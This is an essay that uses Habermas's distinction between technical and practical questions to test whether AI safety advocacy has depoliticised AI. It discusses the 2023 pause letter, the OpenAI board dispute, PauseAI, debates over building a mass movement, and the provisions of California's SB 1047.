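# Has AI safety advocacy made AI political again? Law, polls and protest against the charge of depoliticisation

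## What does it mean to say that AI safety has depoliticised AI?

AI safety is a field of research and campaigning that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes. Its researchers study problems such as how to make an AI model do what people intend (the "alignment problem") and how to find out, before a model is released, what it could help a criminal do. Its campaigners try to change laws, public opinion and the conduct of companies. The field reached a much wider audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

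Critics say that AI safety has *depoliticised* AI. They argue that society ought to debate in public what AI is for, who should control it and whether some kinds of it should exist at all, but that these questions have ended up with specialists who treat them as engineering problems. Supporters of AI safety answer that they have done the opposite by sponsoring bills, publishing polls and marching on AI companies. Whether that answer works depends on what "depoliticised" means. The word has a fairly exact history, much of which leads back to the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas.

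Habermas made his name in 1962 with a history of the *public sphere*, his term for the meetings and media in which private citizens discuss matters of common concern. He argued that in the coffee houses, salons and journals of the eighteenth century, readers who had learnt to criticise novels went on to criticise governments. By the middle of the twentieth century the habit had decayed. Interest groups bargained with each other without involving the public, and used public relations to steer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he thought that little remained for the public to do except acclaim decisions that others had already taken. *Acclamation* here means approval from people who had no part in framing the question. Habermas's essays on technology from later in the 1960s explain how a whole population might settle for such a role.

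### Technical and practical questions

In *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture given at a summer school at Korčula in Yugoslavia, Habermas (1968) distinguishes technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions concern the choice between alternative means to a given goal. Practical questions concern the acceptance or rejection of norms, the rules of collective life that people can, with good reasons, support or oppose. Habermas later allowed an English translation on condition that readers take the lecture as a rough summary of themes from elsewhere, chiefly his longer and more difficult essay of the same year, "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'".

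Habermas used "practical" to mean something close to the opposite of the hands-on work the word suggests in English. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* points out that he was adapting Aristotle's contrast between *techne*, skill in making things, and *praxis*, conduct among other people.

Suppose that cars queue every morning on a street outside a school. An engineer can find the traffic-light timing that clears the queue fastest, and nobody gains anything by putting the timing to a vote. Whether the street should keep serving commuters or be given to the children is a different kind of question. Counting cars and accidents helps with it but can't settle it, because the residents disagree about what the street is for. The two questions are easy to confuse. A council that hires a consultant to "solve the congestion" has already decided, without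 debate, that the street is for moving cars.

Developers have a workable method for making a language model follow instructions. People compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Researchers can test whether the method works and improve it when it fails. Whether a company should build the model, and for whom, is a practical question that would remain open even if the model followed instructions perfectly.

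The AI example doesn't separate technical from practical questions as cleanly as it seems to. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology and persistent critic of Habermas, objects that no technical reasoning is free of social values. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, explains that, on this view, if Habermas treats technology as neutral means-to-end reasoning, he cannot criticise the biases that designers build into it and has therefore depoliticised technology himself. In the AI example, somebody has to tell the people who compare the model's answers what a good answer is, what the model should refuse to do, and whose wishes prevail when the user and the company want different things. Those are practical questions, and answering them is part of the engineering.

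Oraldi thinks that Feenberg is right about neutral rationality but wrong to conclude that Habermas's theory leaves no room for a political criticism of technology. On Oraldi's reading, the fault is that Habermas tends to equate technology with technical reasoning, and one can drop that equation and keep the rest of the theory. That seems right, and it means that the distinction applies to questions rather than to people or departments, since the same engineer can face both kinds of question in an afternoon.

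Habermas worried about what happens when people can no longer tell the two kinds of question apart, not about technical control as such. His older colleague Herbert Marcuse hoped for a radically different science and technology, but Habermas disagreed, arguing that mastering nature with tools is a project of the human species as a whole.

### How politics turns into maintenance

Habermas wrote the 1968 essay *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* in honour of Marcuse, who had argued that technical reason has domination built into it. The essay opens with the sociologist Max Weber, for whom "rationalisation" meant first of all that standards of rational decision spread into more and more areas of society. Habermas then explains in stages how that spread could come to function as an ideology, a set of beliefs that shields an unequal order from questioning.

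He starts from nineteenth-century liberal capitalism. Its defenders could say that nobody ruled anybody, because worker and employer met in the market as free parties and exchanged equal values. From the last quarter of the century, governments began to intervene to keep the economy from breaking down, stabilising trade and making up for some of the damage markets did. Once a government visibly steers the economy, people stop believing the story about free exchange, and rulers have to justify their power openly again. They cannot go back to tradition, because nobody would believe in that either.

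According to Habermas, the old story gives way to a state guarantee of growth, job security, a stable income and the chance to get ahead through schooling. Citizens give their loyalty in return, and private control of capital stays in place. This bargain makes politics "strangely negative", because officials concentrate on eliminating dysfunctions and on "the prevention of system-endangering risks". They promise to keep the system going, without offering a picture of the good life as older rulers had.

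Habermas gives two reasons why practical questions drop out at this point. Technical tasks do not depend on public discussion, so discussion becomes superfluous. It also becomes a nuisance, because citizens might ask why the system has the boundaries it has and why the state's tasks appear as technical ones. The new politics therefore requires a depoliticised population, and he adds that the mass media take on the job of securing one.

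Habermas explained why people accept this by pointing to a second development. Since the late nineteenth century, industry, science and state-commissioned research (much of it military) had merged into a single system, and economic growth had come to depend on it. Scientific progress therefore appears to be an "independent variable" that advances by its own laws and that politics must follow. This is the *technocracy thesis*, which holds that technical progress determines policy, so experts can replace political debate. Its defenders in West Germany included the sociologists Hans Freyer and Helmut Schelsky and the philosopher Arnold Gehlen, and Habermas asked readers to take his lecture as a response to such writers. He called the thesis false, arguing that social interests still determine the direction, functions and pace of technical progress, though they have become hard to see. But people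 who believe the thesis find it natural that they can decide only which team of leaders will run the administration.

He thought technocratic belief was an odd ideology because it offers no image of justice. Earlier ideologies offered one, however dishonest, and critics could use it against the people who promoted it. Technocratic belief serves people's interests as consumers and employees but represses their interest in taking part in the decisions on which their lives depend. Oraldi adds that efficiency becomes its highest value and the only test of a solution.

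The phrase in Habermas's lecture about preventing system-endangering risks could come from the mission statement of an AI safety organisation, which helps the critics' case, but the resemblance is limited. The risks that Habermas's state prevents are risks *to* an economic order and its growth, whereas the signatories of the pause letter wanted to interrupt one of the main sources of that growth. They also have to reject at least the first half of the technocracy thesis, that technical progress cannot be stopped, since nobody demands a pause in something they think is unstoppable. That half better fits people who say today that ever more powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. The critics have a stronger case on the second half, that experts can stand in for public argument.

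### Experts, politicians and the public

Habermas dealt with this half in an earlier essay, "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion" (1963), which appears in English alongside the 1968 essay in *Toward a rational society* (1970). It distinguishes three models of how experts and politicians divide their work.

In the *decisionistic* model, experts supply facts and means, and political leaders choose the ends. That choice ultimately has no rational basis, because the model treats values as subjective preferences that argument cannot change. Leaders therefore either choose between competing values or add up people's preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes the public's role as expressing periodic acclamation or disapproval.

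In the *technocratic* model, experts also set the goals, or seem to. Economic growth, social stability and national security count as "objective necessities" (*Sachzwänge*), and politicians earn legitimacy by finding the right advice and following it. By definition, what kind of growth to pursue and whose security to protect are no longer open to debate.

Habermas rejected both because each assumes that values and techniques are separate. In his *pragmatistic* model they shape each other. What people want depends partly on what they learn is possible, and what scientists develop depends partly on what people want, so experts and politicians have to question one another and be ready to revise their views. They cannot do this well in private, because the needs at issue are those of citizens, who must be able to voice them and judge the results. Habermas thought that only this model is necessarily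 connected with democracy. He was not hopeful about it, because a depoliticised population has no working forum in which to do its part. In *Technology and Science as »Ideology«*, the collection named after the 1968 essay, he left it as a task for the future to work out how citizens might bring the power of technical control back under their own consensus.

The three approaches would differ in how they decide, for example, whether a company may release a *frontier model* (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. Under decisionism, testers report the danger, a minister weighs it by her own judgment, and voters can dismiss her a few years later. Under technocracy, the testers compare the result with a threshold that other specialists drew up, and the minister signs the decision that follows. In the pragmatistic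 case, the people who run hospitals and water plants, and the people who use them, hear the findings and ask what the model is for. They may argue that the threshold is in the wrong place, and the specialists have to answer them.

Does the last arrangement work better? Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, turned the three models into types of government and looked for them in the alcohol-prevention policies of the Swiss cantons, which have wide freedom in how they run such programmes. He surveyed the cantons in writing and judged them on the design of their policies and on what they delivered. Cantons where administrators dominated had the broadest and most adequate policy designs, while delivery was better where either scientists or politicians had much influence. Overall, the best results came where administrators were in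 charge and had close ties to the scientific community. That is close to technocracy, and it is evidence in its favour. But these measures show only how well a government pursues the prevention of alcohol abuse once it has taken that on. They cannot show whether the right people settled the practical question of how far a state should interfere with drinking.

Holst and Molander, two social scientists in Oslo, go further. They write that rational political decisions are hard to make without relying extensively on expert advice and even on expert decisions, and that most citizens seem to accept this and to trust the institutions that give experts a privileged place. The first claim applies especially to AI, because whether a model will deceive its operators is a question of fact that a vote cannot settle. Habermas would not have disputed that claim. The second is weaker evidence against him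 than it seems, because he would predict widespread acceptance in a depoliticised society. But this is also a weakness in his position, because if acceptance counts as a symptom of depoliticisation, it is hard to say how a population that had freely and sensibly chosen to trust its experts would look any different.

### The charge against AI safety

The pause letter is the best text for testing the charge, because its signatories put practical questions in plain words. They asked whether we should let machines flood our channels of information with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, or develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. They clearly treated AI as a political matter, adding that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions.

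The letter proposes that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. It also lists things for governments to set up, including regulators, a certification system and liability rules. In Habermas's terms, the charge against the letter would be that its signatories begin with a question for everyone, *whether* to build certain machines, and end with a question for specialists, *how* to build them safely. The public loses its place because it has no named part in the procedure. A protocol can establish that a system is safe, but it doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects to the system even if it is safe, say because it will do her job.

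The signatories can reasonably reply that a pause would allow time for the debate the critics want, and that new regulators would act under laws that parliaments pass. They could add that a letter of a page or two is too short to set out detailed political procedures. A weaker form of the charge survives, because the letter leaves open how the public would come to decide the questions it begins with.

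Several well-known critics reached a similar position without drawing on Habermas. Days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a statement against it. The letter had cited their paper on the harms of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). They argued that the race towards ever larger AI experiments is a series of decisions companies make for profit, not a preordained path on which the only choice is how fast to run. They wanted people whom AI systems already harm, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say in those decisions. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from present harms, but that complaint is about the choice of topics rather than about who decides. A few months later, in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science*, the philosopher Seth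 Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that a mainly technical agenda could not deal with the critical questions about AI. They called for an approach that takes in the people and institutions around the machine. The policy analyst Brian Chen fears that the AI safety project could create a "techno-bureaucracy".

Neither the statement nor the editorial appeals to Habermas, and Chen's word, though close to the technocratic model, does not by itself commit anyone to a theory of late capitalism. This matters because the two versions of the charge need different evidence. An agenda full of technical work and short on everything else is enough to show that AI safety has *neglected* politics. The stronger, Habermasian charge is that technical treatment of a question replaces public argument about it, and that this suits a social order that could not withstand much argument. Anyone who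 makes this charge has to identify a question that people would otherwise have argued over and now, because of the experts, do not. This is hard to show for AI, because the public was hardly debating frontier models before 2023, so campaigners can say there was no debate to displace.

The field's own literature is also partial evidence against the stronger version of the charge. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the technical and moral sides of alignment are bound up with each other. He held that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with widely differing moral beliefs can endorse. That is a practical question in Habermas's full sense, and it is well known in the alignment literature. A critic can rightly reply that Gabriel is still one expert writing for others, and that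 the people whose agreement he seeks have not yet had a say.

To depoliticise a practical question is to remove it from public argument by treating it as technical, inevitable or private. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement accused the industry of treating the outcome as inevitable. A company treats the question as private when it decides under its own policy which model to release and when. The public then doesn't even get to disagree with experts, because the decision belongs to the firm. In his 1968 lecture, Habermas also included the private control of capital among the things that had dropped out of discussion. A movement can undo one form of depoliticisation and leave the others alone, or even make them worse. For example, campaigners who move a decision from a company to a panel of specialists make it less private, but they also turn it into a technical question.

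### Politicisation, repoliticisation, democratisation

The reply to the charge, that advocates have made AI political, uses a word with at least three meanings.

*Politicisation* is the concept that researchers can measure. Pieter de Wilde, Anna Leupold and Henning Schmidtke defined it in 2016 to study the European Union, which within a few decades had gone from a matter for diplomats to the subject of angry referendums. Their definition has three components. The issue becomes more salient, meaning that people attach more importance to it and the press covers it more. The circle of those involved expands from a few officials to parties, movements and ordinary citizens. Opinion also polarises, as people take opposing positions. The definition deliberately leaves out the quality of the argument, so that researchers can establish that politicisation has happened without first deciding whether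 it was good.

*Repoliticisation* happens when a question that had dropped out of public argument returns to it. Habermas expected something of the kind from the student protesters of the 1960s. He thought they were objecting to a society that had reduced its common life to growth and private gain, rather than asking for a larger share of income or leisure. In his view this objection struck at the society's weak spot, because it could hand out rewards but had trouble explaining what they were for. But in 1967, at a conference in Hannover soon after a policeman had shot a student dead at a demonstration, he called the student leader Rudi Dutschke's model of direct action outside the law "left fascism". He later conceded that the phrase was too harsh, and he lost the student movement's trust for about a decade. The thought behind his criticism was still consistent, since a question can return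 to politics through threats and force without becoming any more open to reasons.

*Democratisation*, in the sense that follows from Habermas, is a change that makes binding decisions depend on reasons that the people affected could examine and contest in public. (He worked out the institutions for this much later, in *Between Facts and Norms*, published in 1992.) This is a demanding standard. A debate that changes no binding decision does not meet it. The decision must depend on the reasons, so that better arguments could have changed the result, and the people affected must have had a real chance to examine and contest those reasons.

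The dispute over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023 showed the difference between politicisation and democratisation. On the 17th the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with its members. All three components of politicisation followed within days. The question of who should run a leading AI company was on front pages around the world. Staff, investors and many commentators joined a dispute that had until then involved a handful of directors, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Opinion split into camps, which much of the press described as caution against speed, although it was never certain that the directors had quarrelled about this.

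Within five days Altman was back, with a largely new board. The directors, executives, investors and staff had settled the matter among themselves. No public body took part in the decision, and neither did the roughly hundred million people who used ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, each week. OpenAI describes its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so by its own account the decision affected everyone. The public followed the affair closely, and many people had strong views about it, but the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman stayed private.

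## What is the reply, and why did AI safety advocates turn to the public?

The dispute at OpenAI took place in front of the public but did not involve it. AI safety campaigners have spent several years trying to involve it, and the reply to the charge of depoliticisation rests on that record. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. To depoliticise a question about AI is to remove it from public argument.
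2. AI safety advocates have taken the question of dangerous AI to legislatures, opinion surveys and the streets.
3. People who take a question to such places are putting it into public argument, not removing it.
4. So the charge of depoliticisation is false of AI safety.

A follower of Habermas could accept the definition at the start, but the conclusion only seems to follow, because the meaning of "AI safety" shifts along the way. The advocates who sponsor bills and organise marches are a small part of a field that also includes alignment researchers and the staff who draft companies' release policies. Some doctors campaign for a sugar tax, but that doesn't show that the public has a say in how cardiologists treat their patients. Similarly, a march outside a laboratory doesn't show that the marchers have any part in the safety team's decisions.

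Researchers disagree about who belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition that includes all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including harms that people in the field have often treated as marginal, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. By that definition, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote against the pause letter, are AI safety researchers too. Interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked people in the field what mistakes the movement had made, and the answers varied widely. These disagreements are a problem for the critics as well, since they cannot fairly hold the marchers responsible for a company's release policy. Defenders of the movement can fall back on the claim that *some advocates* have not depoliticised AI, which is easier to defend but shows less.

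The reply also assumes that whatever happens in a legislature, a survey or a protest counts as public argument. Opponents of a bill can answer it at hearings, but people who take a survey choose among options that somebody else wrote, and protesters have usually settled on their demand beforehand. The question may also narrow from whether to build AI to how to build it, as it did in the pause letter. If a legislature debates only safety tests, advocates have started a public argument, but not about whether anybody should build AI.

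Few people make the whole reply in print. The closest text is *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* by AISIG, a student group in the Dutch city of Groningen. It argues that the struggle for safe AI is inherently political and that technical solutions are not enough, because AI systems and society shape each other. But the group is calling for AI safety to become political, which suggests it thought this hadn't happened yet. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* offers a better premise, arguing that nobody can stay out of politics while asking governments to regulate computing power, impose liability on the richest companies on Earth and sign treaties with rivals. Most other campaigners provide only material for the reply, because they write about bills and protests without discussing whether they are "repoliticising" anything.

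### Where the charge fits the record

Much of the field's work before it turned to the public fits the charge fairly well. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) surveyed 29 lines of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They also listed social conditions that would make the risk worse, such as a race between developers or a breakdown in how people discuss the danger. They thought discussion might break down if researchers raised too many false alarms, if they kept findings secret for fear of misuse, if the subject reminded everyone of science fiction, or if it became "politicized". By this they meant that views on the danger would become tightly linked to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change already were.

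That is a narrower meaning than political scientists give the word. Critch and Krueger feared polarisation along party lines. They did not object to press coverage or to more people joining in, and they wanted researchers to feel able to speak honestly to the public, so it would be unfair to quote them as enemies of democratic politics. The charge of depoliticisation is stronger against their remedy, which was to watch whether public and expert opinion about the risks agreed. They didn't say which side should change its mind if the two disagreed, but I doubt many of the AI researchers they were writing for would have thought it was the experts.

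Krueger has since put more weight on politics. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he argues that safety is not purely a technical problem, because no developer has enough reason to pay for something expensive that benefits everybody.

The field's dealings with governments are better evidence for the critics than anything in its research papers. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about AI policy, says advocates arranged for independent experts to talk to important decision-makers. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak met several, and Leicht credits those meetings with two early successes, the world's first government AI safety institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Much of AI safety grew out of effective altruism, the movement for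 doing good by careful calculation, and Leicht traces the method to a decision inherited from that movement to be an "elite movement" with little to offer the general public.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in an online AI politics publication, calls this the "inside game". Its supporters took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. Some went further and recommended presenting AI risk as a technical problem to keep the parties from fighting over it, citing the rescue of the ozone layer as a model. Another idea was to use "Secret Congress", the American term for bills that pass with votes from both parties because hardly anybody is paying attention. This is close to Habermas's technocratic model, except that he described a condition that societies drift into, while these people chose it as a tactic. They had a respectable reason, since a party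 fight might have stopped any bill from passing.

Lobbying officials directly got results. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had wanted. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. A Habermasian would say the public doesn't defend rules that nobody argued for in public. That may be true of the executive order, though any president can cancel a predecessor's order, popular or not. It explains less about the AI Act, which an elected parliament debated for years.

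### From open letters to a protest group

The pause letter of March 2023 was the first big departure from the inside game. More than a thousand people had signed it when it appeared, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Anyone could sign online, and the total later passed 30,000. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later. But the letter introduced people to the question of whether to stop AI development.

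Some sympathisers now think the letter came too soon. One commenter on *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2025), regretted that advocates had acted before AI mattered to ordinary people, so that opinion polarised early. He quoted a post saying that the letter should have waited until spring 2026, because a pause would need the general public to be scared.

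On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign too because, unlike the pause letter, the statement called for no specific action. It also gave no reasons, so readers could decide whether to trust the signatories but had no argument to examine. It therefore contributed less to public debate than the letter, which at least raised questions that readers could answer for themselves.

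PauseAI started in the same month. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht to campaign for an international halt to the development of models more powerful than GPT-4. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The letters had relied on famous signatories, whereas PauseAI needed members, and anyone could join. Meindertsma was not an AI researcher and had come to the subject through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His history supports both sides, because the warning came from a specialist but he decided for himself, as a layman, what to do about it.

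Two years later, many insiders had come to think they needed the public. Leicht explains why the old method of briefing politicians had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew that they knew little about AI, so they welcomed experts, who could attach their own policies to the briefing. By 2025 the politicians either knew more or thought they did. They could also find out in one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and nobody who had taken a side still looked neutral. Meanwhile, the industry was spending heavily. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back "pro-AI" candidates.

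Safety advocates had little to counter that money. Leicht notes that safety rules poll well, but that AI safety is absent when people rank the issues they care about. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, found most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", according to Transformer. One of its members wrote in the magazine Waging Nonviolence (2025) that AI campaigns had stayed separate and local, each about a specific harm, and had not joined into anything like the climate movement. By 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was arguing that a broader base might be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

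### Should a movement be built?

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, argues that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction or of what preventing it would take. In Alfour's view, think tanks worry about looking respectable because they act as if they had to persuade people who have already heard the arguments. Alfour thinks they should simply tell people about the risk and what preventing it would take.

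In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues against a mass movement, although seven months earlier he had called the lack of vocal public support a weakness. The positions are consistent because he believes that the support already exists and that organising it from above would spoil it. His example is the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill that summer. He thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. Politicians care less about the 5,000 people who turn up than about the larger mood they seem to represent. If it emerges that AI safety funders recruited the 5,000, their turnout is no longer evidence of that mood, and politicians will start to doubt the people who came of their own accord as well.

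Leicht also expects the public to want the wrong things. Useful AI policy changes as the technology changes. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of training computation, its central demand would now be unworkable, and movements find it hard to drop a demand. The people who join would also bring concerns about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, which are easier to campaign on than loss of control over a machine. Leicht calls the likely outcome "capture". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, similarly told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the situation, mentioning the argument over how much water data centres use.

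From a Habermasian point of view, the "capture" that some advocates fear would make the reply to the charge of depoliticisation true, because the people who join a campaign would be deciding what it is about rather than merely approving a question that experts wrote for them. Still, Leicht and Nguyen are right that a false claim about water remains false however many people support it. Participants need to be able to change the agenda, and somebody needs to be able to tell them when they have a fact wrong.

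A reader objected that no small group in San Francisco had the right to decide who discusses a danger to his children. Leicht replied that democratic engagement clearly mattered and that he opposed only strategic efforts to build it. He preferred narrow organisations with real constituencies, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people concerned about abusive images.

There is also a factual disagreement about whether protest helps or hurts moderate groups. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactics, but according to Social Change Lab's research the protests made home insulation a much bigger issue, and moderate organisations then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but doubts that people would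 see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors may well fund both.

### Parties and neutral experts

Nearly everyone in this dispute fears that AI will become as polarised as climate change. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that his movement must avoid polarisation "at all costs". Ngo sees a source of polarisation within the field itself, because some people fear that AI will give anybody the means of mass destruction and want central control, while others fear that a few companies or officials will control AI and want that control spread more widely. He thinks both have a point and would like rules with checks and balances that both could trust, modelled on the US Constitution. He also warns that a movement can do great harm with good intentions, and even claims that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. A commenter replied,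 reasonably, that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it.

Most questions reach a binding decision through parties, though the fear of them is understandable. Leicht observes that a cause in a major party's platform will eventually get its chance, since majorities change. He thought that in 2025 AI safety was close enough to the Democrats to suffer for it under Trump, but not close enough for the Democrats to fight for it. Advocates who want AI to be a prominent public issue without dividing people are asking for something that democratic politics seldom provides. Even so, party loyalty would damage the debate in Habermas's sense, because people who take their view from their party have stopped weighing reasons.

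Max Winga, a former physicist who works with Alfour at ControlAI, proposes a way to go public and stay out of party politics. In *You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer* he advises experts to warn about AI and keep their other opinions private. He imagines a national dispute about a species of alpine worm, in which an AI expert who posts against the worms loses everyone who likes them and changes no one's mind. He does want experts to take a side on AI. In a comment on the same post, he wrote that it would be better if nearly everyone in technical safety research stopped and warned the world instead.

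Several readers doubted that this kind of neutrality is still possible. One argued that audiences are very good at guessing an expert's politics, and that experts who claim to have none lose credibility as a result. Another pointed out that within about an hour of the post, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had named effective altruism as an enemy during a dispute with Anthropic. Winga took this as proof of what happens when experts stray into politics. It seems at least as likely that an official in a dispute will treat people as political opponents even if they never took a side.

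Stephen Casper, a technical safety researcher, thinks the field should worry less about its image and more about institutions. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which reliably do what their owners intend and still endanger everyone. An AI that obeyed its operators perfectly would leave us in the same position, so he wants safety advocates to work on government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. Like the critics, he argues that a purely technical account of the danger benefits AI companies, because it directs fear at the machines and away from the people who own them.

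### Does it matter that the motive is tactical?

Many of these advocates turned to the public because talking to ministers had stopped working. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes political will as a funnel that policymakers pass through in stages. The funnel includes no feedback from policymakers to the people persuading them. Habermas would call this *strategic action*, in which one person tries to bring about a result by influencing another. He contrasted it with *communicative action*, in which people try to reach agreement and each is free to reject the other's reasons.

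Yet a question can return to politics whatever the motives of those who raise it. A company that sues to keep a scandal quiet often starts a public argument it never wanted. British abolitionists, whom Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK holds up as a model in Transformer, carefully planned how to combine pressure on members of Parliament with popular support, and this did not make the argument any less public. They ended the slave trade twenty years after founding their committee in 1787. They had an advantage over PauseAI, because readers in 1789 could judge a former slave's account of the crossing for themselves, while readers today have to take most estimates of extinction risk on trust.

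The motive starts to matter when the organisers have something to hide. Habermas remarks in *Between Facts and Norms* that opinions made prominent by undeclared money or organisation lose their credibility once people learn where the support came from. Leicht makes the same point on tactical grounds when warning about recruited crowds.

Advocates' motives matter again when the public's answer is not the one they wanted. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cautions that advocates who correct popular mistakes about AI can sound as if they were guiding an uneducated mass. The post recommends common ground, especially the widespread dislike of so much wealth and power in so few hands, because people with different worries often want similar policies. But a worker who objects even to a safe model wants something else, and a purely tactical advocate would lose interest in her. By then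 she has joined the argument and can continue it without the advocate.

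## Did SB 1047 and the bills that followed let elected bodies decide?

SB 1047, a California bill, is advocates' best example of an argument that reached a vote. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Committees and both houses voted on it nine times before the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature published every draft and its staff's analyses, so anyone can check which reasons people gave and which reasons changed the text.

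In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they propose it, help write it and find witnesses. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the non-profit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which is mainly concerned with concentrated economic power.

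### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. No model known at the time was that large. A company that trained a covered model further became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

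The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

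Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's attorney general on request. After training, it had to assess the model and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

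Developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from warning the authorities about a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, this clause would have given insiders a legal way to report their fears. The attorney general could publish such complaints and could also sue. If a violation had caused injury or damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the first penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones 30 per cent. For the cheapest covered model, the first penalty could be up to $10 million.

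### Who would have decided what

People could dispute all of this in the open while it was a bill. Once it was law, they could dispute rather less.

| Question | Who would have decided it |
|---|---|
| Which harms are critical | The legislature, with courts interpreting "other grave harms" |
| Which models the law covers | The legislature until 2027. After that a state agency would set the computing threshold with an appointed board's approval, while the $100 million threshold stayed in the statute |
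| How to test a model and when to shut it down | The developer, in its own protocol |
| Whether a risk is "unreasonable" | The developer before release, and the attorney general and a court if it came to a lawsuit |
| What auditors have to check | The state agency, with the board's approval |
| Whether anyone should build such models | Nobody, because the bill took for granted that companies would |

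*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives the reasons for letting an agency move the computing threshold. Models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless, in which case testing them all would waste everyone's time, or smaller models might be dangerous. The committee also saw a democratic problem in letting a regulator choose whom to regulate and how strictly. Such a regulator needed "transparency, accountability, and public participation", so the committee put a board over it.

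By August this Board of Frontier Models had nine seats. Five were for a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Two were for academics who specialised in AI. Only the two members appointed by the Senate Rules Committee needed no particular background, so at most two of the nine would have come from the general public.

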